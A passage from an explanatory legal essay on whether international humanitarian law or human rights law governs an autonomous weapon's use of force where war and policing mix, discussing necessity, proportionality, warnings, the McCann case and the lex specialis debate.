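# Which Law Should Govern an Autonomous Weapon's Use of Force Where War and Policing Mix

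## What are the two bodies of law, and what is a mixed setting?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and how they must treat people who are not fighting. Human rights law protects individuals against states in both peace and war, and among other things it forbids states to kill arbitrarily. Both limit when soldiers and police may shoot, but they set different standards. IHL lets a party to a conflict attack enemy fighters on sight, while human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. An army that occupies a foreign city, or that hunts an armed group inside its own country, can come under both standards during a single patrol. An autonomous weapon, which picks its targets and fires without further human intervention, could too.

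### Where the law comes from and whom it binds

IHL began as custom, and states have been writing it into treaties since 1864. The best known are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded and sick, prisoners of war and civilians, and which every state has ratified. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 restrict weapons and tactics. Two Additional Protocols of 1977 combined these two kinds of rules. Some states have never joined the Protocols, but many of their rules bind everyone as custom. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation behind the Conventions, spent eight years studying that custom and found 161 rules, according to its plain-language guide *Violence and the Use of Force* (2011).

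Human rights law rests on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) and on regional treaties for Europe, the Americas and Africa. Lawyers turn to two non-treaty UN documents for the practical detail of police work, the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials (1979) and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990).

IHL binds states and non-state armed groups equally. Human rights law formally binds only states, though a group that controls territory firmly enough to act like a government may take on human rights responsibilities in practice. Gaggioli (2013), in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts*, reported on a meeting at which the ICRC asked 22 practitioners and academics from 16 countries to work through cases where the two bodies of law overlap. A few of them objected that a state fighting insurgents must obey both sets of rules while the insurgents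 must obey only one. The imbalance is real, but their objection is about what the law ought to be, and the great majority at the meeting held that human rights law does apply in armed conflict.

IHL applies only during armed conflict and occupation, and only to acts connected with them, whereas human rights law applies at all times. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a government may suspend some human rights if it officially proclaims the emergency and goes no further than the situation strictly requires, but it may not suspend the right to life. The European Convention on Human Rights makes one exception, for deaths that result from "lawful acts of war", but Gaggioli noted that as of 2013 no European state had invoked it and the European Court of Human Rights had never raised it unprompted.

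Where human rights law applies is more disputed. The United States and Israel, among others, have denied that their human rights obligations apply to what their forces do abroad. Human rights bodies and the International Court of Justice hold that they do, and most of the experts thought this was beyond question where a state has effective control of the territory, as an occupier does.

### Conflicts and the people in them

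Most of the argument over force in war turns on eight terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International armed conflict | Any armed confrontation between two or more states, however small | Two armies exchange fire across a border for an afternoon |
| Non-international armed conflict | Sustained fighting between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups | An army fights an insurgent force that holds several towns |
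| Occupation | A foreign army has in fact taken over authority in a territory | Troops enter a neighbour's city unopposed and start to run it |
| Combatant | A member of a party's armed forces in an international armed conflict, other than medical staff and chaplains | An infantry private asleep in a barracks |
| Fighter | A member of an organised armed group whom the enemy may attack, because that member's continuous function is to fight | An insurgent machine-gunner |
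| Civilian | Anyone who belongs to neither side's fighting forces | A worker in a weapons factory |
| Direct participation in hostilities | Conduct by which a civilian loses protection from attack for as long as it lasts | A shopkeeper fires a rocket at a patrol |
| Hors de combat | Out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, and so immune from attack | A gunner lying unconscious beside the gun |

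Between states, IHL applies from the first shots. Within a state, it applies only if the violence is more than sporadic and the armed group is organised well enough to sustain operations. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave the standard wording, "protracted armed violence", in the case of Duško Tadić in 1995. Riots don't meet this standard, and a drug cartel's campaign of killings may not either. If it doesn't, the government can rely only on human rights law and its own national law, however heavily armed the cartel is. One expert at the ICRC meeting wanted a third set of rules for such cases, closer to those of war, but many of the others called the idea dangerous.

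Once a conflict exists, IHL applies well beyond the battlefield. The Tadić decision extended it to the whole territory of the warring states or, in an internal conflict, to all the territory under a party's control. That includes towns with no fighting, where human rights law also applies.

Direct participation in hostilities is the hardest of the eight terms to apply. Neither the Geneva Conventions nor their Protocols define it. The ICRC published guidance in 2009 after six years of work, but it still has critics, some of whom reject its test for who counts as a fighter. Financing a fighting force does not seem to be enough on its own to count as direct participation. Early in the war in Afghanistan, some NATO commanders wanted to treat drug lords as participants because they financed the Taliban. Many of the countries with troops there objected, and the coalition came to treat operations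 against drug lords as law enforcement. IHL requires soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian when they are in doubt.

### The task decides, not the uniform

Lawyers divide the rules on force into two "paradigms". The conduct of hostilities paradigm, or "hostilities rules", consists of the IHL rules on attacks: distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing excessive civilian harm) and precautions (checking the target and sparing civilians where feasible). The law enforcement paradigm, or "law-enforcement rules", consists of the rules on using force to keep order, which come mainly from human rights law.

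Gaggioli's experts agreed that the paradigms describe sets of existing norms and create no new legal regime. The paradigms do not correspond exactly to the two bodies of law, because IHL contains some law-enforcement rules of its own. For example, the Hague Regulations of 1907 oblige an occupier to restore public order, and the Third Geneva Convention treats firing on an escaping prisoner of war as an extreme measure, which a warning must always precede. IHL can therefore apply to a situation while its rules on attacks do not.

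Under international law, the task determines which rules apply, whether soldiers or police carry it out. Some experts at the meeting proposed roughly that soldiers should always come under hostilities rules and police under law-enforcement rules, but most rejected this. Police officers who join a battle are taking part in hostilities, and soldiers who break up a street fight are policing. The UN Code of Conduct likewise counts military personnel who exercise police powers as law enforcement officials. A country's national law may bar its army from police work, but that does not change the international rule. If a state formally merges a police force into its army and notifies the enemy, the officers become combatants, which changes who may lawfully shoot at them but does not settle which rules they must follow when they use force themselves.

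A mixed setting is a place or operation in which some uses of force fall under hostilities rules and others under law-enforcement rules. Such settings are common because most conflicts today are non-international. In these conflicts, armies fight in populated areas against people who are usually both military opponents and criminals under national law, and the same troops often have to keep order there. In one case discussed at the ICRC meeting, prison guards may have to apply both sets of rules within a minute. Captured fighters riot and some try to escape, while their comrades attack the guards from outside. The experts agreed that the guards may treat the attackers as enemies in battle but must use graded force, with warnings first, against the prisoners, who are hors de combat.

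### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure properties such as heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals. It fires when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. No person chooses the particular vehicle it fires at. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The definition covers landmines, some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target, and the automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Apart from mines, armies mostly use these weapons against military objects,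 away from civilians, with an operator watching who can intervene.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms, and since 2017 through a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) similarly characterises an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still falls in this category if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand. A UN transcript of the group's discussions gives a more exact test. A system is autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it determines which members to strike, but not if the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves. None of this is treaty law yet.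 Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave the group until 2028 to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

A person selects each target for a remote-controlled weapon. Armed drones of this kind may navigate on their own, but, as Brehm (2017) pointed out in *Defending the Boundary*, they do not choose what to attack. Decision-support software recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack them.

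A single change in configuration can move a weapon from one of these categories to another. The Super aEgis II, a sentry gun in the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea, can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, according to its maker, DoDaam. The original version could fire by itself, but customers were uneasy about that, so the company added a step requiring an operator to unlock the gun. Without that step, the same hardware is an autonomous weapon.

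Brehm's account of who buys such guns also gives reason to doubt that autonomous weapons will stay on battlefields. Customers in the Gulf reportedly use the Super aEgis II to guard three Emirati airbases, a Qatari armoury and the ruler's palace in Abu Dhabi, and others have installed it at pipelines, power plants and airports. An airbase may come under military attack, but most people who climb a power plant's fence are trespassers. Brehm concluded that IHL would never be the only law governing these weapons and often would not be the main one. But much of the diplomacy has dealt with IHL alone, and the ICRC expressly set law enforcement aside in its 2025 paper. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) raises the issue, warning that autonomous weapons built for use against people could end up being used for policing.

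### A car that does not stop

The ICRC also asked its experts about soldiers in a non-international armed conflict who are manning a clearly marked roadblock when a car approaches at high speed and ignores the order to stop. Gaggioli recorded their answers. If the soldiers know that the driver is a fighter, or a civilian directly participating in hostilities, hostilities rules apply and they may attack. If they know that the driver is an ordinary civilian, law-enforcement rules apply. Nobody at the meeting disputed either answer. Very often the soldiers will not know which the driver is. The experts broadly agreed that the soldiers must then escalate from warnings through lesser force to lethal force, but they did not agree on which body of law requires this.

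Most of the experts attached little importance to the purpose of the roadblock and looked instead at the driver's status, function or conduct. The governing law therefore depends on the purpose of the particular shot, which may be to defeat an enemy or to enforce an order to stop, and not on the unit's general mission. The same burst of fire at the same car can be either combat or policing, and the car's speed is not enough to determine which.

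A soldier at the roadblock can leave the question open until the car is close enough that children are visible in the back seat. If an autonomous gun is used instead, the people who design and deploy it must deal with the question earlier, because the target profile, the sensors, the warning and any less-lethal option must all be in place before the car appears. A profile such as "vehicle that crosses this line above a set speed" fits both a suicide bomber and a driver whose brakes have failed. The ICRC (2026) observed in a newer edition of its paper that, after activation, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike. If the law depends on who is in the car, the user also cannot know in advance which law will apply to the shot.

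Legal obligations bind people, so people remain responsible for applying the right body of law when they use an autonomous weapon. Brehm concluded that humans must keep enough control to determine in time which rules govern each use of force, and to adapt the operation when the applicable rules change. Designers and commanders must therefore choose among three options before deployment. They could confine the weapon to places where only hostilities rules can apply, hold it to the stricter standard everywhere, or give it a mode for each set of rules and a reliable way of switching between them.

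## How do the two laws differ on when a person may be killed?

Armies and police forces both test a decision to use force for necessity, proportionality and precaution, but IHL and human rights law define these terms differently. Someone trained in one law can easily reach the wrong answer under the other.

The IHL versions come mainly from Additional Protocol I, which covers wars between states and occupation. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, largely the same rules bind the parties to internal conflicts. The human rights versions begin with two treaty articles. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life "arbitrarily" but does not list which killings are not arbitrary. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, leaving aside the death penalty, a state may cause death only through force that was "no more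 than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent a detainee's escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection.

Human rights courts and committees regularly rely on the detailed standards in the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) when deciding whether a killing was arbitrary.

### Necessity

Under IHL, whether killing a person counts as necessary depends mostly on how that person is classified. Article 48 of the Protocol, the rule of distinction, requires an attacker to classify every target as military or civilian. Under Article 52, an object such as a bridge or a warehouse is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. No article applies a similar test to an enemy soldier, so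 a tank driver eating lunch far behind the front is a lawful target. Gaggioli described this as a presumption that attacking a combatant or fighter is militarily necessary, even if the danger that person poses is remote.

For civilians the presumption runs the other way, under Article 51, and Article 50 extends it to anyone whose status is in doubt.

The ICRC interprets the rule on fighters less permissively. In its view, troops may not kill a fighter whom they clearly could capture, or otherwise put out of action, without additional risk to themselves. This would matter most where an army controls the area and is looking for one particular person, much as police would. The view was highly controversial among the experts the ICRC consulted.

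Human rights law requires the state to justify its force against each person on the facts of that moment, so officers may not shoot anyone because of who they are. Under Principle 4 of the United Nations document, officers must try non-violent means first, and may use force only if those means have failed or have no prospect of working. Principle 9 is stricter about firearms. Officers may fire only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, to arrest a person who presents such a danger and resists, or to stop that person's escape. If the officer intends to kill, the shot must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

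The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, leaves less room for argument than Principle 9 about whether police may use lethal force against a dangerous person who runs. The committee, made up of independent experts who monitor the Covenant, concluded that police may not use potentially lethal force to stop an escaping suspect or convict who poses no "serious and imminent threat" to others. Its comments don't formally bind states, but courts and governments give them considerable weight.

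Under the same comment, killing that complies with IHL is generally not arbitrary, so Article 6 can apply on a battlefield without outlawing war. But this covers only force that is part of the conflict. Opinio Juris' *The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36* (2019) reads the committee as leaving all other force in wartime under the last-resort rule, and quotes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which took that position expressly. A soldier who shoots a looter during a civil war must therefore show that the shot was a last resort to protect life, even if heavy fighting is under way two streets away.

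### Proportionality

IHL, in Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol, forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must weigh expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects against the expected military gain. The target's life is not part of this comparison. If no civilians or civilian objects are at risk, this test does not limit an army that sends fifty soldiers against a single enemy sentry or drops a large bomb on the sentry.

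The Protocol does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Commanders have to weigh the two with no common unit, based on what they expect before the attack. An attack is therefore not disproportionate merely because it kills more civilians than anyone could reasonably have foreseen, and it may have been unlawful to launch even if it happens to kill nobody.

Under human rights law, the target's life counts in deciding whether force is justified. The ICRC's *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations*, a factsheet for governments, describes weighing the harm that officers expect to cause, both to the person who poses the threat and to bystanders, against the harm they would avert and the importance of their aim. Principle 5 likewise requires force to be in proportion to the seriousness of the offence.

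This makes proportionality a separate limit from necessity. Suppose a thief is running off with a stolen radio and the only way to stop him is to shoot. The shot may well be necessary for the arrest, but it is disproportionate because the thief threatens nobody's life. Under hostilities rules, shooting a fighter who is running off with a stolen radio raises no problem unless it endangers civilians.

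The two laws also treat bystanders differently. IHL permits civilian deaths that are not excessive. Law-enforcement rules require officers to avoid harming bystanders as far as possible, a stricter standard but not an absolute one. In *Andronicou and Constantinou v Cyprus* (1997), Cypriot police stormed a flat where a man was holding his fiancée captive, and their fire killed both of them. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to life.

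### Precautions, warnings and surrender

Article 57 of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected civilian harm is excessive. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. These duties take the planned attack as given and limit the harm to people other than its target.

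Precautions in law enforcement have the more ambitious aim of making force unnecessary. Under Principle 2, governments should equip officers with a range of weapons, including non-lethal ones, and with shields, helmets and bullet-proof vests. An officer in a vest can wait longer before firing. Gaggioli cites *Hamiyet Kaplan v Turkey* (2005), in which Turkish security forces raided a home and killed armed members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in the gunfight that followed. The European Court found the violation in the preparation and the later inquiry, not in the shooting. The officers had no non-lethal weapons and no training in non-lethal arrest.

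Both laws require warnings, but the law of war requires them for civilians and the law of policing for the target. Article 57 requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The warning lets civilians leave, and attackers owe none to the fighters they target. Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves, make clear that they intend to fire, and give the person enough time to obey. They may skip the warning if it would put them at undue risk, risk death or serious harm to someone else, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless.

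Under IHL, the person under attack generally has to initiate surrender. Article 41 protects a fighter who surrenders only if the intention is clear, and it protects anyone hors de combat only while that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Article 40 forbids an order that there be no survivors, but an attacker generally need not pause to offer surrender. One of the Protocol's few exceptions is for an airman who parachutes from an aircraft in distress and lands in enemy territory. Troops on the ground must give him a chance to surrender unless he is plainly committing a hostile act.

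Officers under law-enforcement rules must themselves give a suspect the chance to surrender, since arrest is their default. In 1982 the Human Rights Committee found that Colombia had violated the right to life, even though it was fighting a guerrilla war at the time. Police had lain in wait at a house in Bogotá and shot unarmed people whom they suspected of being guerrillas. The committee based its finding partly on the fact that the police had given no warning and no opportunity to surrender.

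### Planning an operation: McCann v United Kingdom

The leading case on planning arose from a shooting in Gibraltar on 6 March 1988. Soldiers of the Special Air Service (SAS), a British special forces regiment, were there to help arrest three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage. Their superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. As the soldiers closed in, each suspect seemed to reach for something, and the soldiers shot all three dead. The suspects turned out to have no weapons or detonator, and their car contained no bomb. Investigators later found a large quantity of the group's explosives in Spain.

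In 1995, the European Court of Human Rights judged the soldiers separately from the operation and cleared them. It held that force can be lawful if it rests on an honest belief that the person using it had good reasons to hold at the time, even if the belief proves wrong. The Court reasoned that demanding more would place an unrealistic burden on people who have to decide in seconds.

But the Court found, by ten votes to nine, that the operation as a whole had violated Article 2. The authorities let the three in when they could have arrested them at the border. They made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was mistaken, or that the three were only on reconnaissance. A soldier who looked briefly at the outside of the car noticed that the aerial was out of place and reported a suspect car bomb, but the soldiers who fired were told there was definitely a bomb. The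 Court held that by passing on "a series of working hypotheses" as certainties, the planners had made lethal force almost unavoidable. The danger was greater because the soldiers, who hit Savage with sixteen bullets, had been trained to keep firing until the suspect was dead.

Nine judges dissented and raised serious objections, accusing the majority of hindsight. An arrest at the border might not have produced enough evidence for a trial, and the suspects, once released, could have tried again with a better idea of what the authorities knew. A chance police siren may have caused the movements that led the soldiers to fire. An inquest jury in Gibraltar had already returned a verdict of lawful killing by nine to two, and the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, had found no violation by eleven to six. With opinion so divided, the case is a poor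 guide to how much care is enough. Its principle that planners must organise an operation so as to minimise the use of lethal force "to the greatest extent possible" has lasted better. The dissenters did not contest it, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has developed a similar duty.

Under law-enforcement rules, the errors about the bomb, the button and the likely reaction to a challenge decided the case. If there had been an armed conflict and the three had counted as fighters in it, hostilities rules would have applied, and those errors would not have made it unlawful to shoot them, because the soldiers had correctly identified them as IRA members. Nobody would have had to consider arresting them at the border either.

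The reasoning in *McCann* extends easily to an autonomous weapon. If engineers built a hypothesis about hostile behaviour into a target profile, the state could be responsible for the resulting death even though the weapon had worked as they intended.

### After a death

*McCann* also established that the duty to protect life includes a duty to investigate. The Court reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing would achieve little if nobody had to examine killings by the state. The United Nations principles require officers to report any death or injury promptly, and give the dead person's dependants access to an independent process. The Human Rights Committee says an investigation must be independent, impartial, prompt, thorough, effective, credible and transparent. Where a killing may have been unlawful, a criminal inquiry is normally necessary, and disciplinary measures alone are not enough.

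IHL obliges states to search for and prosecute people suspected of the gravest war crimes, but it does not require an army to open an inquiry each time it kills an enemy fighter, which would be impossible in a large battle. The committee says that states must also investigate suspected violations of the right to life in armed conflict, and should generally disclose their criteria for attacking people. In combat, then, the duty to investigate normally begins when a violation is suspected. In law enforcement, any use of a firearm requires a report, and a death requires a detailed one for review by administrative and judicial authorities.

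A force that uses autonomous weapons for policing would therefore need records that let an outsider reconstruct why the weapon fired, even when everyone in the force believes it fired correctly.

### One armed man under both laws

Suppose an army is fighting an organised armed group inside its own country. A man is standing 300 metres from the wall of an army base with a rifle on his shoulder and two civilians beside him. The guards know from reliable intelligence that he is a fighter. The table shows whether he may be killed under each set of rules, then changes one fact at a time, each time starting from the original scene. It does not address which set governs.

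| Change to the scene | Under hostilities rules | Under law-enforcement rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guards may shoot him without warning, unless they expect excessive harm to the two civilians | They may not shoot. They can order him to put the rifle down and send a patrol to arrest him |
| He is asleep | They may still shoot. The ICRC would require capture if it clearly involved no added risk, but others dispute this | They may not shoot. Arrest has become easier |
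| He runs away | They may still shoot, because running away is not surrender | They may not shoot, unless he poses a serious and imminent threat to life and nothing less will stop him |
| He aims at a guard | They may still shoot | They may shoot if no lesser measure would protect the guard. They must warn him if there is time, and avoid hitting the civilians as far as possible |
| He drops the rifle and raises his hands | They may not shoot | They may not shoot |
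| The guards do not know who he is | They may not attack while they are in doubt, and a rifle alone may not settle the matter | They may not shoot, for the same reasons as in the original scene |

Under hostilities rules, it makes almost no difference whether the man is sleeping, running or aiming, because he remains a fighter throughout. At most, it changes the military advantage of stopping him. That advantage is greater if he is about to kill a guard than if he is asleep, so the guards could accept a somewhat greater risk to the civilians. Under law-enforcement rules, the guards may not kill him while he is sleeping or running, but may do so under certain conditions when he is aiming. His membership of the armed group is at most evidence of what he may be about to do.

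Under law-enforcement rules, too, the guards must consider more than whether he is aiming. If they can get behind their wall and call on him to stop, shooting may not yet be necessary, but if he is aiming at a colleague caught in the open, it probably is. No stun gun reaches 300 metres, so the realistic alternatives are to take cover, use a loudspeaker and wait. The guards may also be mistaken, since a man who raises a long object to his shoulder at that distance could be holding a camera with a large lens. After *McCann*, an honest mistake need not make the shot unlawful, but a court would ask what reasons the guards had for their belief and what their commanders had told them to expect.

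The choice of weapon matters under both laws. One carefully aimed rifle shot puts the civilians at modest risk. A mortar round would probably kill all three people, and many commanders would consider two civilian deaths excessive for one fighter with a rifle, though the Protocol sets no numerical limit. Law-enforcement rules effectively exclude the mortar even if the man is aiming, because the guards must use the least force that will work.

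### Where IHL is the stricter law

IHL forbids some things that human rights law allows, so a cautious commander who applied law-enforcement rules everywhere could still violate IHL. Law-enforcement rules are therefore not simply hostilities rules with more conditions, though the table may suggest they are.

The most important case is the direct attack on civilians, which Article 51 bans without any exception for military need. The enemy's crimes do not lift the ban, because the same article prohibits reprisals against civilians and keeps the attacker's duties in force even if the enemy uses civilians as shields. An armed robber who threatens to kill a shopkeeper for money is not taking a direct part in hostilities, however dangerous he is. Hostilities rules therefore give a soldier no authority to attack him, but law-enforcement rules allow the soldier to shoot him as a last resort to save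 the shopkeeper.

IHL is also stricter about some weapons. An 1899 Hague Declaration banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, because they cause worse wounds than a soldier needs to inflict. The ICRC regards the ban as customary law for all armed conflicts, although the United States never joined the declaration and rejects a blanket prohibition. Many police forces issue expanding bullets for ordinary duty. These bullets tend to stop inside the person they hit, so they are less likely to kill someone behind that person, and they may end a threat with fewer shots. Police still need to justify the choice, since Principle 11 calls for a ban on ammunition that causes unwarranted injury.

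The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 draws a similar line for tear gas and other riot-control agents. States may use them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but not as a method of warfare. One reason is that troops who are gassed cannot easily tell tear gas from something deadly, and may retaliate with something worse. The ICRC lists tear gas among the "less lethal" means available to police, but cautions that it can kill in an enclosed space. Under this odd but well-settled rule, soldiers in battle may shoot the armed man outside the base but may not use tear gas to drive him away.

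The two laws also differ on deception. Police officers often make arrests in plain clothes. Under Article 37 of the Protocol, a soldier who kills, injures or captures an enemy by pretending to be a civilian commits perfidy, which violates IHL. The SAS soldiers in Gibraltar wore civilian clothes, and the Court did not treat this as a breach of the right to life. In a war between states, the same clothes might have made the killings unlawful even though the targets were legitimate.

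These differences complicate the option of holding an autonomous weapon to the stricter standard everywhere. Human rights law is usually stricter about when to shoot, but IHL is sometimes stricter about what to shoot with. A designer also cannot safely combine the stricter rule on every point. Suppose a guard system has a loudspeaker, tear gas and a gun. Human rights law would require it to use the gas before the gun, but IHL would forbid the gas in combat. If the designer removed the gas to satisfy IHL, the system would have no option between warning and shooting, making it more likely to kill in exactly the situations where human rights law requires a lesser step. An instruction to "apply the stricter law" would have to specify which law that is for each rule and each weapon.

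## When both laws apply, how is the governing standard chosen?

No treaty specifies which of the two standards governs a particular shot. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 do not mention human rights law, and the human rights treaties contain very little about war. Judges and lawyers have therefore worked out the choice case by case. They agree on which standard governs a tank battle and which governs the use of force against a shoplifter, but they disagree most about an enemy fighter whom the army could arrest.

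### The International Court of Justice's formula

Most accounts of how to choose the governing standard begin with a 1994 request from the UN General Assembly, which asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Some states argued that any use would violate the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Others argued that the Covenant protects people in peacetime, and that the law of armed conflict alone determines which killings in war are unlawful.

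In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court held that the ban on arbitrary killing continues to apply in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict, as "the applicable lex specialis", determines what counts as arbitrary in hostilities. Lex specialis is Latin for "special law", and the term comes from a maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one. If a city bans dogs from its parks but separately admits guide dogs, the rule on guide dogs prevails.

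The Court returned to the subject in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. It rejected Israel's argument that the Covenant did not apply there, and sorted rights into three groups: those governed only by IHL, those governed only by human rights law, and those governed by both. It again called IHL the lex specialis. But it did not list which rights belong in which group, so the sorting does little to help decide which law governs a particular killing.

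*Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) was a binding judgment between two states. Uganda's army had occupied part of eastern Congo, and the Court found that its troops had killed and tortured civilians there. The judges repeated the three groups and held that both laws must be taken into account, but this time they left out lex specialis. Some of the experts in Gaggioli's report took this to mean that the Court was abandoning the idea. But the Court may simply not have needed it, because the murder of civilians violates both laws and there was no conflict to resolve.

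Later cases partly support the experts. In *An Update on the Relationship Between IHL and IHRL* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), international lawyer Marko Milanovic reviewed three ICJ advisory opinions and one European judgment from 2024 and 2025. He concluded that both courts have clearly stopped using lex specialis to describe how the two laws relate. They now apply IHL and human rights law together and interpret them harmoniously. Milanovic welcomed the change but noted that none of the four was a hard case, in which one law permits a killing that the other forbids. But states have not given up the term, and in the European case 26 governments asked the court to use it.

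### Does IHL displace human rights law or inform it?

Lawyers have read the 1996 formula in two ways. On the displacement reading, IHL replaces human rights law on any matter that both cover, as the guide-dog rule replaces the ban. On the interpretive reading, human rights law still governs the killing, and IHL defines "arbitrary".

Suppose a soldier shoots and kills an enemy soldier in a trench during a war between two states. The killing is lawful under the Covenant on both readings, but they differ on later review and on gaps in IHL. On the displacement reading, a human rights body has nothing to examine, and human rights law does not fill the gaps. On the interpretive reading, the body can examine whether the soldier complied with IHL, the state must investigate a suspected violation, and the human rights standard remains available wherever IHL has no clear rule.

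Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia and Spain told the European court that lex specialis has two functions. It can give one rule precedence over another when they conflict, or it can help a court interpret a rule, in which case it displaces no body of law as a whole. Milanovic distinguished total displacement, partial displacement and a weaker principle of interpretation, and criticised the ICJ for failing to distinguish them clearly in its 2025 opinion on climate change. Brehm's study of autonomous weapons uses partial displacement, under which human rights limits apply to such a weapon in armed conflict except where IHL displaces them.

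The Human Rights Committee adopted the interpretive reading in General Comment 36, which says that Article 6 continues to apply to the conduct of hostilities, that the two laws are complementary, and that IHL may be relevant to interpreting Article 6 "when the situation calls for" it. Bourgeois and Perrin (2019) call this last phrase vague in *The Use of Force for Mission Accomplishment*. They take it to require a link between the lethal force and a particular theatre of hostilities, and regret that the committee did not take a clear position on where hostilities rules end and law-enforcement rules begin. Their criticism is fair, because a commander needs to know when hostilities rules apply, and the comment explains only how to judge a killing once they do.

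In *The Alchemy of the Right to Life during the Conduct of Hostilities*, Waschefort writes that, under the prevailing approach, compliance with IHL determines whether a death in hostilities was arbitrary. He proposes that courts instead consider the values behind the right to life in each context, so that a breach of IHL would not automatically make a death arbitrary. This would be fairer to an attacker whose technical error played no part in the death, but it would give soldiers less certainty in advance.

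A minority of states reject both readings because they hold that human rights law does not govern hostilities at all. Several took this position before the ICJ in 1996, and Russia made a similar argument about some of the complaints in the European case. A few of the ICRC's experts agreed, reasoning that human rights law concerns a state's relationship with its own people and matters in war only as policy, because the aim of a war should be a peace in which states respect human rights. This position is hard to reconcile with the treaties. Article 15 of the European Convention lets governments suspend some rights "in time of war", which would be pointless if the Convention did not apply in war. The view still matters in coalitions, because one partner's lawyers may reject a legal duty that another partner's courts will enforce.

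### A conflict that interpretation may not resolve

The interpretive reading depends on the word "arbitrarily", which appears in the Covenant and in the American and African treaties. The European Convention does not use the word, and its Article 2 lists the purposes for which a state may use lethal force, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. Killing an enemy soldier asleep in barracks serves none of these purposes. A government could rely on the Convention's exception for "lawful acts of war" only if it formally derogates, and none has done so for this purpose.

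Dill argues in *Towards a Moral Division of Labour between IHL and IHRL* that the two laws conflict because soldiers who follow IHL's principles will systematically breach the right to life. She thinks lawyers who try to reconcile the laws through interpretation are refusing to acknowledge this. Her opponents can point to *Hassan v United Kingdom* (2014), in which the European Court read IHL's detention powers into the Convention, although the Convention's list of permitted grounds for detention does not include holding prisoners of war and Britain had not derogated. Judges could read IHL's rules on killing into the Convention in the same way, but that would be a bigger step because they would be adding a ground for taking life to a list that the drafters meant to be complete.

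The European Court of Human Rights came close to this question in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). The court held that IHL never completely excludes the Convention's guarantees, and that it would use IHL to interpret them. It also acknowledged that, without a derogation, the two laws might conflict in a way that no interpretation could resolve. But it examined only the military attacks that Ukraine alleged were unlawful under IHL, so it never had to rule on a killing that IHL allows. Nakashidze points out in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore* (2025) that Russia took no part in this stage of the case, so nobody argued that any of the attacks complied with IHL.

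The court did apply IHL's targeting rules directly to the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 civilians. The missile came from a Buk launcher operating without the other vehicles in its system. According to the Dutch government, the radar of a launcher used this way can positively identify only its own side's military aircraft and labels everything else, including airliners, a "foe". The court found that nobody had taken steps to verify the target, and that the launch violated both IHL and Article 2. The two laws led to the same result because the victims were civilians, but the choice between them matters when the target is a fighter.

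### Status or control

Lawyers mainly use two tests to choose between hostilities rules and law-enforcement rules when a state uses force against a fighter.

Under the status test, the rules on hostilities apply if the target is a member of enemy armed forces, a fighter, or a civilian directly participating in hostilities. The person's location and the ease of an arrest make no difference. The word "status" fits best in wars between states, where IHL defines combatants. In internal conflicts, lawyers look at the person's function in the armed group or at what the person is doing.

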